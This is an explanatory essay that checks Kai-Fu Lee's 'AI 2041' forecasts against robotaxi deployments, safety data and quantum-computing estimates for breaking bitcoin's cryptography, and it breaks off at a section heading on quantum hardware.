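# Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts on self-driving cars, quantum computing and autonomous weapons in "AI 2041"

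## The book, its two stories and its 80 percent rule

In *AI 2041* (2021), subtitled *Ten Visions for Our Future*, the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan imagine the world in 2041. Each of the ten chapters opens with a short story by Chen set in that year and closes with an essay in which Lee explains the technology and gives his view of where it is heading. The essay in the sixth chapter, "The Holy Driver", covers self-driving cars. The essay in the seventh, "Quantum Genocide", covers two largely unrelated subjects, quantum computers and autonomous weapons. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of particles and might one day break the codes that protect bitcoin. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action.

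Lee wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on speech recognition, worked for Apple, Silicon Graphics and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. He then founded the venture capital firm that became Sinovation Ventures and, in 2023, the AI company 01.AI, which builds language models. Chen, a former colleague of Lee's at Google, left the technology industry to write. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, credits him with twelve Chinese Nebula Awards.

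### How Lee and Chen made the book

Lee started with what he calls a "technology map". For each technology, he estimated when it would mature, how long developers would need to gather data and improve the AI, and how easily a company in a given industry could build a product from it. He also noted possible obstacles, such as regulation, and conflicts that might make a good story. Chen then invented characters, settings and plots to fit the map. Lee wrote his essays last. Chen writes in his introduction to *AI 2041* that he, Lee and their team also read recent research papers, talked to people in the industry, visited AI companies and took part in a World Economic Forum workshop.

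Because of this order of work, the technology in a story reflects Lee's judgment, but the events are Chen's. A scientist's attempt to take revenge on the world, for example, is part of Chen's plot and is not one of Lee's forecasts. Chen also decided at the outset to work against the usual dystopian AI story and imagine futures that he and Lee would like to live in, though "Quantum Genocide" is a fairly obvious exception.

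### The two stories

The hero of "The Holy Driver" is Chamal, a talented and cocky young gamer from Sri Lanka. In the excerpt printed in the magazine MotorTrend (Lee and Chen, *The Holy Driver*, 2022), a mysterious Chinese project has recruited him to play what looks like another driving simulation. He quickly climbs to the top of the training center's ranking list, and technicians then send him on missions. Some are outlandish, such as an alien invasion, and others are uncomfortably realistic, such as a terrorist attack that makes roads crumble and cars crash into one another. He slowly works out that when he steers on his screen, a real vehicle moves in another country.

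A long retelling on a personal blog, tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, gives some background. Chamal's father drove for a living until self-driving vehicles changed the trade, and the family needs the money. In the decisive mission, a tsunami is six minutes from Singapore, the city's automated traffic system has broken down, and more than a hundred self-driving vehicles are malfunctioning.

Chamal's job is remote driving, in which a human steers the vehicle from a distance. As Wolfe noticed in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041* (2022), a review for the science fiction magazine Locus, this makes the story an odd way to promote self-driving cars. Lee's essay discusses the benefits of autonomous vehicles, but in the story a "ghost driver" takes a vehicle over from its AI and foils a terrorist attack with maneuvers that Wolfe finds no more high-tech than a chase in a Fast and Furious film. Wolfe thinks Chen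 let his storytelling instincts get the better of him. The story can also be read more charitably, as a forecast that a fleet will drive itself on ordinary days but need people on extraordinary ones, which is more cautious than predicting a fleet that never needs them.

"Quantum Genocide" is a revenge thriller. The Computer History Museum's *AI 2041* (2021), a notice for a talk by Lee, describes a rogue quantum computer scientist in Munich who imperils the world with AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The scientist uses a quantum computer to steal bitcoin and attacks with a swarm of autonomous drones. Accounts differ on the setting. Mal Warwick on Books, a reader's review site, places the chapter in Keflavik, Iceland. Wolfe's list of the book's settings includes both "Europe" and Iceland, so the plot probably moves between the two.

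Chen's plot gives one villain both a quantum computer and autonomous drones, but the two technologies need not arrive together. An army can buy autonomous drones without a quantum computer, and a thief with a quantum computer may have no interest in drones, so the two forecasts should be judged separately.

The villain is also a questionable choice. He is a private individual with a grudge, and Robbins complains that the book as a whole leaves out corrupt, self-serving tyrants who use powerful AI tools. This is a serious gap when the subject is weapons, since states buy most of them. Lee makes his own case about autonomous weapons at greater length outside the story, in the chapter's essay and in an article for The Atlantic.

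### What "80 percent" commits Lee to

Lee limits the stories in *AI 2041* to technologies that, according to his introduction, have "a greater than 80-percent likelihood of coming to pass" by 2041. He allows that he may have overestimated some and underestimated others. The introduction does not include a calculation for this figure. Lee instead cites his four decades in AI research and product development, the $3 billion in technology investments under his management, and his advisory work for governments. That experience is a reason to take his judgment seriously, but readers cannot recompute the estimate from it.

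Lee also says that he avoids speculating about fundamental breakthroughs and relies mostly on extending existing technologies. For example, Mal Warwick on Books quotes him as not expecting, by 2041, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything a human can, because researchers had made little progress on creativity, reasoning, emotions and several other things. Self-driving cars fit this policy well because they were already on the road in 2021, and so do autonomous weapons, whose parts mostly existed. The quantum chapter fits much less well, though Lee's "mostly" leaves room for it. In 2021 nobody had a quantum computer that could break bitcoin's codes, and finding new uses for the existing machines would not have produced one.

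Lee's wording makes 80 percent a minimum, but if the figure is taken as exact, about two of every ten such claims should fail. All ten would come true only 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so a forecaster whose ten claims all came true probably set his percentages too low. Robbins reports that Lee's introduction lists over 70 innovations under the rule. Out of 70, about 56 should arrive, and if the claims are independent, any total between 49 and 63 would be unremarkable.

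Three claims provide far less evidence about a forecaster's accuracy. If three independent forecasts each have an 80 percent chance of coming true, all three will come true 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table compares a forecaster whose 80 percent estimates are accurate with one whose claims each have only a 50 percent chance of coming true.

| Forecasts that come true, out of three | Chance if each is 80 percent likely | Chance if each is 50 percent likely |
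|---|---|---|
| Three | 51.2% | 12.5% |
| Two | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| One | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| None | 0.8% | 12.5% |

Surprisingly, two hits and a miss (the second row) are almost exactly as likely from the coin-flipper as from the accurate forecaster. That result would barely help a reader judge which one Lee is, and it certainly would not refute him. Two misses would count against him by about four to one, and three by about sixteen to one. Three hits would favor him by about four to one.

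These calculations assume that Lee's three forecasts are independent, but they are not fully so. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons both need machines that recognize objects and act on what they detect, so progress in one tends to go with progress in the other. Quantum computers depend on quite different hardware. Correlation makes it more likely that all three forecasts come true or that all three fail. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance that all come true would rise from 51 to 80 percent, and the chance that all fail would rise from under 1 percent to 20 percent.

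A forecast for 2041 can come true early, but it cannot be shown wrong before the deadline unless someone proves the technology impossible. Until then, the technology's absence can only lower one's confidence, and a crude model gives an estimate of how much it should do so by 2026. Suppose the technology has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and an 80 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. The chance that it is still missing after five years is then 0.2 raised to the power of one quarter, or 67 percent. If it is still missing, the chance that it arrives in the remaining fifteen years is 70 percent. Five years without the technology should therefore lower confidence in the forecast by about ten percentage points, or by less if everyone expected the technology to arrive late.

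Lee has a rule of thumb that points the same way. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (2021), an essay that accompanied the book's publication, he wrote that people often overestimate what technologies can do in five years and underestimate what they will do in 20. By that rule, the book should look too optimistic around 2026. That may be right, but it is also convenient, because if every early disappointment can be excused this way, very little can be checked before the deadline. Readers in 2026 can still check whether each technology has moved in the direction Lee described, at roughly the speed his forecasts require, and whether the obstacles he named turned out to be the real ones.

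### What Lee's firm owned

Lee also invested in some of the technologies he was forecasting. Flannery interviewed him in October 2021 for *"AI 2041" Co-Author Kai-Fu Lee Talks About AI's Sweeping Future* (2021), which originally ran in Forbes. Sinovation then managed $2.7 billion, and Lee estimated that about 70 percent of its investments were related to AI. Flannery names seven AI start-ups in its portfolio worth more than $1 billion each. Among them, WeRide and Momenta develop self-driving technology, and Horizon Robotics makes chips for cars.

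Lee also described four investments in driving, without naming the companies. One company moved people or goods around airports, and another moved crates at ports. A third sold add-on products that collect data while helping human drivers. The fourth ran driverless minibuses and was deploying them in three cities that year. He said minibuses were easier than robotaxis (driverless taxis) because their routes are fixed, and that data from the buses would later help with the taxis.

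Lee invests in self-driving companies, which gives him a reason to promote the technology. This interest probably biases his account of how the cars will progress, using data from fixed settings to move to harder ones, more than it biases his date for full autonomy. He told Flannery that cars without a steering wheel or pedals were "at least 10, if not 15, years away", and that it was very hard to invest successfully in that goal because a company would spend money for years with no revenue. He invested instead in simpler problems along the way.

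The seven start-ups also include "Bitman", evidently Bitmain, the Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining machines. Lee's warning that quantum computers could be used to steal bitcoin went against his financial interest here, because it could hurt demand for those machines.

All this was true in 2021. Lee was still chairman of Sinovation according to a biographical note from November 2025. But venture funds commonly sell their shares in the years after a company goes public, and it is unclear whether the firm still has a stake in WeRide, Momenta or Horizon Robotics.

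### The foreword of 2024

Lee had one good opportunity to revise his forecasts when he wrote a new foreword in the summer of 2023 for the paperback, which Penguin Random House's *AI 2041* (2024) dates to March 5, 2024. Most of the foreword concerns ChatGPT and the boom that followed. Lee claims a success with some justification, because in 2021 he had predicted that a successor to the language model GPT-3 could become a platform on which tens of thousands of developers would build applications. He also concedes that he had not known how explosive the change would be. If anything, his policy of extrapolating from existing technology had made his forecasts about language models too cautious. This doesn't mean that he was also too cautious about cars or quantum computers, which depend on physical machines that can't be copied as easily as software.

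The foreword says very little about the three forecasts. It gives the most attention to autonomous weapons, which Lee lists among the dangers that give him and Chen "white knuckles". He writes that the scenario of "Quantum Genocide", with its swarm of autonomous drones, is "not looking so far-fetched at all" two years on. He names no weapon, war or country in support, so he reports a change in his impression without adding evidence. He also expects regulation always to lag behind innovation, which is especially worrying for weapons.

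In the foreword, Lee mentions autonomous vehicles once, in a list of fields that readers should not forget in their excitement about chatbots. He mentions quantum computers only in the chapter's title. Lee changed no dates or percentages in the foreword, so the 2021 forecasts are still the ones to judge.

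## Self-driving cars and the forecast of full autonomy by about 2040

The standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, though the car may sound warnings. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 car with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 (L4) vehicle drives itself without anyone ready to take over, but only in set places and conditions, such as one city in fair weather. A Level 5 (L5) vehicle drives itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

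Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, a reader's notes on *AI 2041*, gives catchier labels: "hands on" for L1, then "hands off", "eyes off", "mind off" and "steering wheel optional" for L5. The last label is a little misleading. A taxi without a steering wheel that runs only in central Phoenix is still L4, because the top two levels differ in where and when the vehicle can drive. An L4 operator can exclude mountain passes and snowstorms, and a car that can't handle a situation can often just stop. An L5 vehicle has to handle everything the L4 operator excludes, so even a very large L4 fleet may be a long way from L5.

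### Lee's dates

According to Principus, Lee expects trials of L5 (full autonomy) around 2030, using better vehicles, "augmented roads" and 6G (the next generation of mobile networks), and thinks L5 could be deployed by 2040. These dates are a reader's paraphrase, but they fit Lee's public remarks. In a How To Academy talk, *Kai Fu Lee* (2021), he described L5 as a car with no steering wheel that can go "anywhere to anywhere" and said it was "probably about 20 years away", later adding "maybe even longer". He gave a similar date in his previous book, *AI Superpowers*. Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future* summarizes that book as predicting that the typical office worker will commute in a public self-driving vehicle by 2040, or perhaps sooner.

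The 20 years Lee gave in the talk are barely compatible with the "at least 10, if not 15" he had given Flannery two months earlier. They are harder to reconcile with his 80 percent rule, because someone who thinks L5 is about 20 years off, and maybe more, should put its chance of arriving by 2041 closer to 50 percent.

### Why he expected it to take so long

Lee argues that because AI learns to drive from data, it is weakest at events that almost never happen. His example in the talk is a baby crawling across the street. He says no self-driving car has recorded babies and puppies crossing roads, and asks how it would learn to tell them apart. He also mentions winding mountain roads and an earthquake that breaks up the pavement.

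He concludes that companies should start where such surprises are least likely. A bus is much easier for AI to drive than a car, although people find it harder because of its size. It follows a fixed route between perhaps 50 stops, mostly on wide, well-paved roads, and the operator can choose a city with decent weather. Lee puts highway driving even before buses. Each setting supplies data that improves the system for the next one. As an example of such improvement, he cites Tesla's "summon" feature, which sends a parked car to its owner. It worked badly at launch and, he says, extremely well once Tesla had gathered more data and sent out updates.

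Lee allowed about ten years for this first phase, which would end around 2031. Companies would start working on robotaxis only after that, and they would still need time to win over the public, get laws passed and show that casualties had fallen.

This argument has a gap. A bus that spends ten years on wide roads in good weather will collect an enormous amount of data about those conditions, but it will meet very few rare hazards, such as a crawling baby, because its operator chose the route partly to avoid them. More data from easy places helps with rare events only if those events occasionally happen there, or if engineers find another way to produce them.

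Lee's other remedy was to change the roads. In the talk he said that smart cities and highways could speed up progress. A road could warn a car that it was swerving or that there was an accident around the bend. Cars could warn one another about a burst tire, and a passenger in a hurry could offer nearby cars ten cents to let them pass. He went further at the COSM technology conference in November 2021, where, as Mind Matters' *COSM 2021* reports, he said he believed "firmly" that true autonomy would "require modification" of highways and cities. He cited Chinese cities that were separating pedestrians from cars, "thereby making autonomous vehicles launchable".

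If full autonomy requires rebuilt roads, rather than just benefiting from them, its date depends on public works, which are slow and expensive. A car that can drive only on rebuilt roads can't go everywhere a human driver can, so it is an L4 car with a large territory. Connected roads also bring a security problem, since a car that acts on messages from unknown senders can be misled by forged ones.

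### Safety, blame and jobs

According to Principus, Lee thinks governments will approve self-driving vehicles for widespread use only once they are safer than human drivers. He expects them eventually to eliminate 90 percent of traffic deaths. In practice, the required standard may be higher. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that we treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human, though he expects this to change with experience.

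getAbstract, in a review of the book, picks out two further problems. Someone has to be responsible when a self-driving car kills a person, and the car may have to choose between hitting one person and hitting several. The first seems the more pressing. Courts and insurers need an answer after every serious crash, whereas a car will seldom face such a clean choice between victims.

Lee expects automation to replace most blue-collar work, including delivery. In the talk, he predicted that forklifts would become autonomous first, then trucks, buses and cars. If he is right about that order, truck drivers should face competition from automation before taxi drivers do.

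### The million Teslas

In 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the following year that could drive without anyone paying attention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he responded by proposing on Twitter to count Tesla's real robotaxis on December 31, 2020. A car would qualify only if it had no human safety driver, if members of the public chose the destination and paid, and if it shared regular streets with human drivers. Brooks predicted that the count would be zero. Lee replied that if a million Tesla robotaxis were running in 2020, "I will eat them", and Brooks agreed to eat half when Lee asked him.

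Both predictions held, since Tesla began driverless rides only in 2025, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. But Lee had taken much less risk than Brooks, because it would have taken a million Tesla robotaxis to prove him wrong and only one to prove Brooks wrong. The exchange shows that Lee could resist hype about a technology he invested in, but it is very little evidence for or against his 20-year forecast. On that longer scale, he was one of the optimists. Brooks quotes Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, as expecting driverless cars to spread over "the next 30 to 50 years", or until between 2049 and 2069.

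### Robotaxis came early

By Brooks's three tests, real robotaxis are now common in some cities. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stumpf puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and its paid rides at more than half a million a week. He says Waymo operates in 15 cities, while Compton (2026) counts 14 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

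Three Chinese companies also operate on a large scale. Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's robotaxi service, drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026). Pony.ai reports its fleet and targets in its quarterly results (*内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). The figures for WeRide, which Lee's firm backed, come from *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

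| Operator | Size in 2026 | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 cars; over 500,000 paid rides a week | 14 or 15 US cities |
| Apollo Go | 34 million km driven in the third quarter | 30 cities, including test sites |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 robotaxis, with a target of 3,500 by year's end | Target of 20 cities by year's end |
| WeRide | More than 1,800 vehicles | More than 60 cities in 13 countries |

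These numbers are not directly comparable, because a "city" may mean a full commercial service or a few test cars, and WeRide's total may include vehicles that are not driverless taxis. According to Stumpf, Tesla, the company in the bet, isn't close to Waymo's scale.

Lee was wrong about the timing of robotaxis. He expected companies to work on highways, buses and other easy settings until about 2031 before turning to robotaxis. In 2026, robotaxis are already a sizable business, which companies built without first collecting a decade of data from buses.

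Lee's order holds up better as a forecast of revenue. 虎嗅网 reports that Pony.ai earned $9.0 million from robotaxis and $22.4 million from trucks in 2022. By 2024 robotaxi revenue had fallen to $7.3 million, while truck revenue had risen to $40.4 million. Trucks, the easier vehicle to automate, brought in money while robotaxis matured, much as Lee had told Flannery they would. Robotaxis have since caught up, supplying about 40 percent of Pony.ai's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the company still made an operating loss of $68.7 million on total revenue of $44.6 million, so Lee's warning that full autonomy would lose money for a long time has held up.

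One reason for the early arrival is that companies can now simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Baidu launched Apollo World, an AI model that simulates the road environment, which the company uses to train its robotaxis. Pony AI also trains its driving system by trial and error in simulated traffic, and argues that only this method can overcome the limits of human driving data. A simulator can repeat Lee's example of a baby crossing the road ten thousand times without endangering anyone. Simulation is less effective against the general problem of rare events, because a simulated world may leave out events that nobody thought of.

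### Ordinary roads, limited places

Robotaxis share ordinary streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, so they did not need the rebuilt cities that Lee described at COSM. Their coverage has also grown faster than any city rebuilds its streets. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of driverless coverage in five areas within a single week.

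Lee said that separating pedestrians from cars would make autonomous vehicles "launchable", but companies have launched thousands of them without it. He could fairly reply that he was talking about full autonomy, and that L4 taxis don't show what L5 requires, though that wouldn't fully answer the point about launching. His weaker claim, that smart roads could speed up progress, may still be true.

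No vehicle on the road today meets the definition of L5. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's service area in each metropolitan region. The twelve largest add up to about 3,900 square kilometers, well under 0.1 percent of US land. Area is a harsh measure because Waymo operates where the passengers are, but L5 requires a car to be able to drive anywhere.

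WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, thinks L5 will come within ten years, or by about 2035. In *WeRide CEO says autonomous driving can't guarantee 100% safety* (Rogelberg, 2025), he describes L5 as driving "on par with the best human drivers". The article places WeRide's own vehicles between L2 and L4. Han has an obvious interest in predicting an early date. His definition also makes L5 easier to reach, because a car could match the best human drivers in Riyadh without being able to drive outside the city.

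### How safe they are

A December 2024 report by the insurer Swiss Re analyzed liability claims and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human-driven cars, as Rogelberg reports. Waymo commissioned the report, which is a reason for some caution, though an insurer that misjudges claims loses money in its main business. More importantly, the analysis covers injuries and property damage, so it can't confirm Lee's forecast of 90 percent fewer deaths. Waymo's fleet was also far smaller at the time.

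Rogelberg also cites a seemingly contrary figure of 9.1 crashes per million miles for autonomous vehicles, against 4.1 for conventional cars. Much of this difference may come from reporting. California's regulator, for example, counts any contact by a robotaxi, however minor, while few human drivers report a scraped bumper. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that by this count Waymo had 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data.

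Deaths are harder to study because they are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier quotes, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries, which would take the fleets of the time decades or even centuries. Waymo now drives 33.3 million miles a quarter in California alone. At that pace it would drive 300 million miles in a little over two years, which is at the low end of the paper's range. A good comparison of death rates should therefore be possible long before 2041.

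Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that robotaxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026), but he cited no study. Pony AI's insurance costs are more informative. Since its latest renewal, the company has paid about 40 percent as much per car as it costs to insure a human-driven taxi, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Insurers set prices for many reasons, but they would be unlikely to charge so much less for cars they expected to crash more often.

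### The people behind the cars

In "The Holy Driver", a hidden human drives a car remotely. Real robotaxis also have hidden humans, but they usually provide remote assistance, which means they advise the car while it keeps control of its own driving. Stumpf writes that Waymo needs staff to steer cars remotely out of traffic jams, but the article he links to for this is about Tesla.

According to Hubbard's figures from the California regulator, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 1,800 times a day. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or about one every 200 miles. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so if the stops are spread evenly over all miles, an average ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2 percent chance of including one.

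This is a big improvement on 2019, when, according to Brooks, Uber was aiming for one safety-driver intervention every 13 miles and falling well short. But the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the present rate, a fleet that size would need about five times as much human help as today's.

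Chen's tsunami scene raises a problem that doesn't show up in these averages. A company with enough help-desk staff for 1,800 stops spread over a day could still be overwhelmed if a disaster confused every car in the city at once. Lee's earthquake example raises the same problem and is probably a better guide to what remains hard than the example of the baby and the puppy.

The clearest setback of 2026 was Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, which lasted more than two months. Service resumed only at the end of July, and access returned gradually. Hubbard links the pause to the summer dip in Waymo's California rides. Lee had put highways first in his sequence because they seemed easiest for AI, and they are easier in one way, since they have no crossings and few pedestrians. But a car that meets a situation it can't handle on a side street can stop and wait for advice, while stopping in a freeway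 lane creates a hazard. Whatever the reason for the pause, it ran against Lee's sequence, because Waymo kept driving in cities while it stayed off freeways.

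## Quantum computers and the theft of bitcoin

According to Principus's notes on *AI 2041*, Lee gives quantum computing an 80 percent chance of working by 2041 and thinks it could then affect humanity more than AI. According to tianpan.co, he counts a quantum computer as working if it has 4,000 logical qubits, made from more than a million physical ones. A physical qubit is one error-prone hardware unit, and a logical qubit is a reliable unit built from many physical ones. Nobody had built such a computer when Lee wrote the book.

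An 80 percent chance falls just short of Lee's own threshold for the book, which is more than 80 percent. It is also higher than the expert opinion he cites would suggest. According to Principus's notes, most experts expect a useful quantum computer in ten to thirty years, or between 2031 and 2051 if counted from 2021. Spreading the probability evenly over that range would give a 50 percent chance by 2041, the midpoint.

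Lee names drug discovery as one world-changing use of quantum computers and thinks they could revolutionize machine learning. He calls a bitcoin heist using a quantum computer "inevitable" and suggests that people may replace their cryptography only after it happens.

### Why a quantum computer doesn't try every answer at once

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each value has a number called an amplitude. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability that a measurement will produce that value. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

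One operation on a quantum computer can act on all the amplitudes together, but a measurement returns only one value, at random, and destroys the superposition. If one candidate in a trillion is right and the machine has only scored them all, reading the result finds the right one with a probability of one in a trillion, which is no better than guessing. Popular accounts often conclude instead that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once, and Lee comes close to this. In Principus's notes, the programmer gives the machine every potential solution and it scores them "in parallel".

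A useful quantum algorithm therefore needs interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so the right sequence of operations can make those of wrong answers cancel out while those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to get very large speedups this way for only a few kinds of problem. For a search through a trillion candidates with no structure to exploit, the best quantum method, Grover's algorithm, still takes about a million steps, the square root of a trillion.

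Even that advantage can disappear in practice. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) consider using Grover's algorithm to mine bitcoin, which means racing to solve the puzzles that add payments to the ledger. They find that even on impossibly generous assumptions, a quantum miner would make only 0.25 trillion guesses per second, while one popular mining machine makes 110 trillion. Quantum computers therefore pose hardly any danger to bitcoin's mining, though they do threaten its signatures.

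Drug discovery is the stronger of the two applications Lee hopes for. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, so quantum computers are well suited to simulating them. The physicist John Preskill wrote in Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) that quantum computers were already running simulations of quantum dynamics arguably beyond ordinary computers. But simulation is only one step in finding a drug, and clinical trials would still take years. The case for machine learning is weaker, at least if it rests on scoring all the solutions in parallel. The claim that quantum computing could matter more than AI is also weaker.

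### Errors and how to correct them

Vibrations, stray magnetic fields and temperature changes can destroy a superposition, a process called decoherence. Lee reports that IBM researchers expected the resulting errors to become much harder to control as engineers added qubits. Adding qubits has this effect only while the hardware's error rate is above a certain threshold.

Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones. Repeated measurements that compare groups of these physical qubits show where an error has occurred without revealing the information itself. If the physical qubits' error rate is below a certain threshold, adding more of them makes the logical qubit more reliable. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to bitcoin and its rival Ethereum, reports that Google's 105-qubit Willow chip operates below this threshold. The obstacle that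 Lee singled out can therefore be overcome, at least on a small scale.

Error correction still requires many physical qubits for each logical qubit. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, designs a code-breaking machine in which each active logical qubit occupies a patch of 1,352 physical qubits, while idle ones share space and need only 430 each. The machine has 897,864 physical qubits and at its busiest holds 1,409 logical qubits of working data, or about 637 physical qubits for each. Lee's figures imply a minimum of about 250 per logical qubit, so his machine would need either much better error correction or several million physical qubits.

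### How the theft would work

The owner of a bitcoin has a private key, a secret number d of up to 256 bits. The matching public key is Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a fixed point G on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. A wallet can calculate Q from d quickly, but no ordinary computer can work back from Q to d in any reasonable time. To make a payment, the owner signs it with d, and anyone can check the signature against Q. A thief who learns d can also sign payments, and there is no bank to reverse them.

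Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, can recover d. It finds the period of a function, which is how far the input must shift before the output repeats. For bitcoin, the function takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the point aG + bQ. Because Q = dG, the result stays the same when a rises by d and b falls by 1, so the pattern of repeats contains the private key, d. The quantum computer evaluates the function on a superposition of inputs and uses interference to cancel results that don't fit the pattern. Ordinary arithmetic then extracts d from the remaining results.

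The older RSA system relies instead on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Shor's algorithm can factor them too. To factor a number N, it finds the period with which the remainders repeat when successive powers of some number g are divided by N. For N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and its neighbors 48 and 50 share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15.

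The retelling on tianpan.co correctly says that the villain of "Quantum Genocide" can crack elliptic-curve cryptography, but Lee's threshold of 4,000 logical qubits looks like a figure for RSA. A well-known circuit from 2003 needs 2n + 3 logical qubits to factor an n-bit number, or 4,099 for the usual 2,048-bit RSA keys. *Quantum Horizon* gives lower estimates for breaking bitcoin's elliptic curve, about 2,330 logical qubits in 2017 and 1,200 to 1,450 in 2026. Lee's threshold is about three times the 2026 estimate, so the theft could happen well before a machine of that size exists.

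The thief first has to find the public key. Payments to the oldest type of bitcoin address record the recipient's public key on the blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger. Babbush and colleagues count just over 1.7 million coins at such addresses, nearly 9 percent of all bitcoin. Most later types record only a hash of the key, a digital fingerprint that even a quantum computer can't practically reverse, and the owner reveals the key only when spending. Many people keep using the same address after that, which leaves their remaining coins open to attack. Taproot, a 2021 upgrade, increased the exposure by recording public keys openly again, and it accounted for over a fifth of transactions in 2025. In all, about 6.9 million coins are vulnerable.

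Around 1.1 million bitcoins are attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor, according to Fortune (2026). The hackers in Chen's story are after these coins, which are a good target technically. Their public keys have been visible for well over a decade and nobody is moving the coins, so even a slow quantum computer would be fast enough to steal them.

A fast quantum computer could also steal bitcoin during a payment. The spender has to reveal the public key, even if it was hidden behind a hash until then, while the payment waits for miners to add it to the blockchain. They add payments in blocks, which arrive at random, about ten minutes apart on average. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine that had done half the calculation in advance could find the private key in about nine minutes. The chance that no block arrives in that time is e to the power of −0.9,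 or 41 percent. In that case, the thief would offer miners a higher fee to process a forged payment first.

### The shrinking machine

When Lee was writing, the leading estimate for breaking RSA was 20 million physical qubits, from Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), so Lee's "more than a million" looked very optimistic. Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million under the same hardware assumptions, mainly because it uses approximate arithmetic and denser storage, but it takes up to a week instead of eight hours.

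Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, then estimated that breaking bitcoin's curve would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. They kept their circuits secret to avoid helping thieves, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. The proof supports their count of logical qubits and operations, but not their estimate of physical qubits, which assumes hardware that makes one error per thousand operations and completes a round of error correction every microsecond.

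A more startling estimate came from the start-up Oratomic, whose qubits are individual atoms that lasers hold in place and move around. Because any atom can interact with any other, one block of atoms can hold many logical qubits, so each logical qubit needs fewer atoms. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs for breaking a 256-bit key like bitcoin's. The smallest has 9,739 qubits, but by the paper's formula it would take about 900 days. Singularity University notes that the team developed its error correction with the help of AI, which Lee thought quantum computing might outdo.

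| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | Bitcoin's curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes, or about 9 to 12 with preparation |
| Cain and colleagues, balanced design | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | About 264 days |
| Cain and colleagues, fast design | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days |

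*Quantum Horizon* also cites a higher estimate, a 2022 calculation by Webber and colleagues that breaking bitcoin's curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits.

Running time matters a great deal because each key needs its own attack. Early miners received 50 coins at a time, and if Satoshi's coins are still in separate lots of 50, they have about 22,000 different keys. A single machine would need about 140 days to take them all at nine minutes per key, and 600 years at ten days per key. A thief could save some time by attacking several keys in one run, and would start with the richest addresses, but the theft would still be gradual.

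### How close the hardware is

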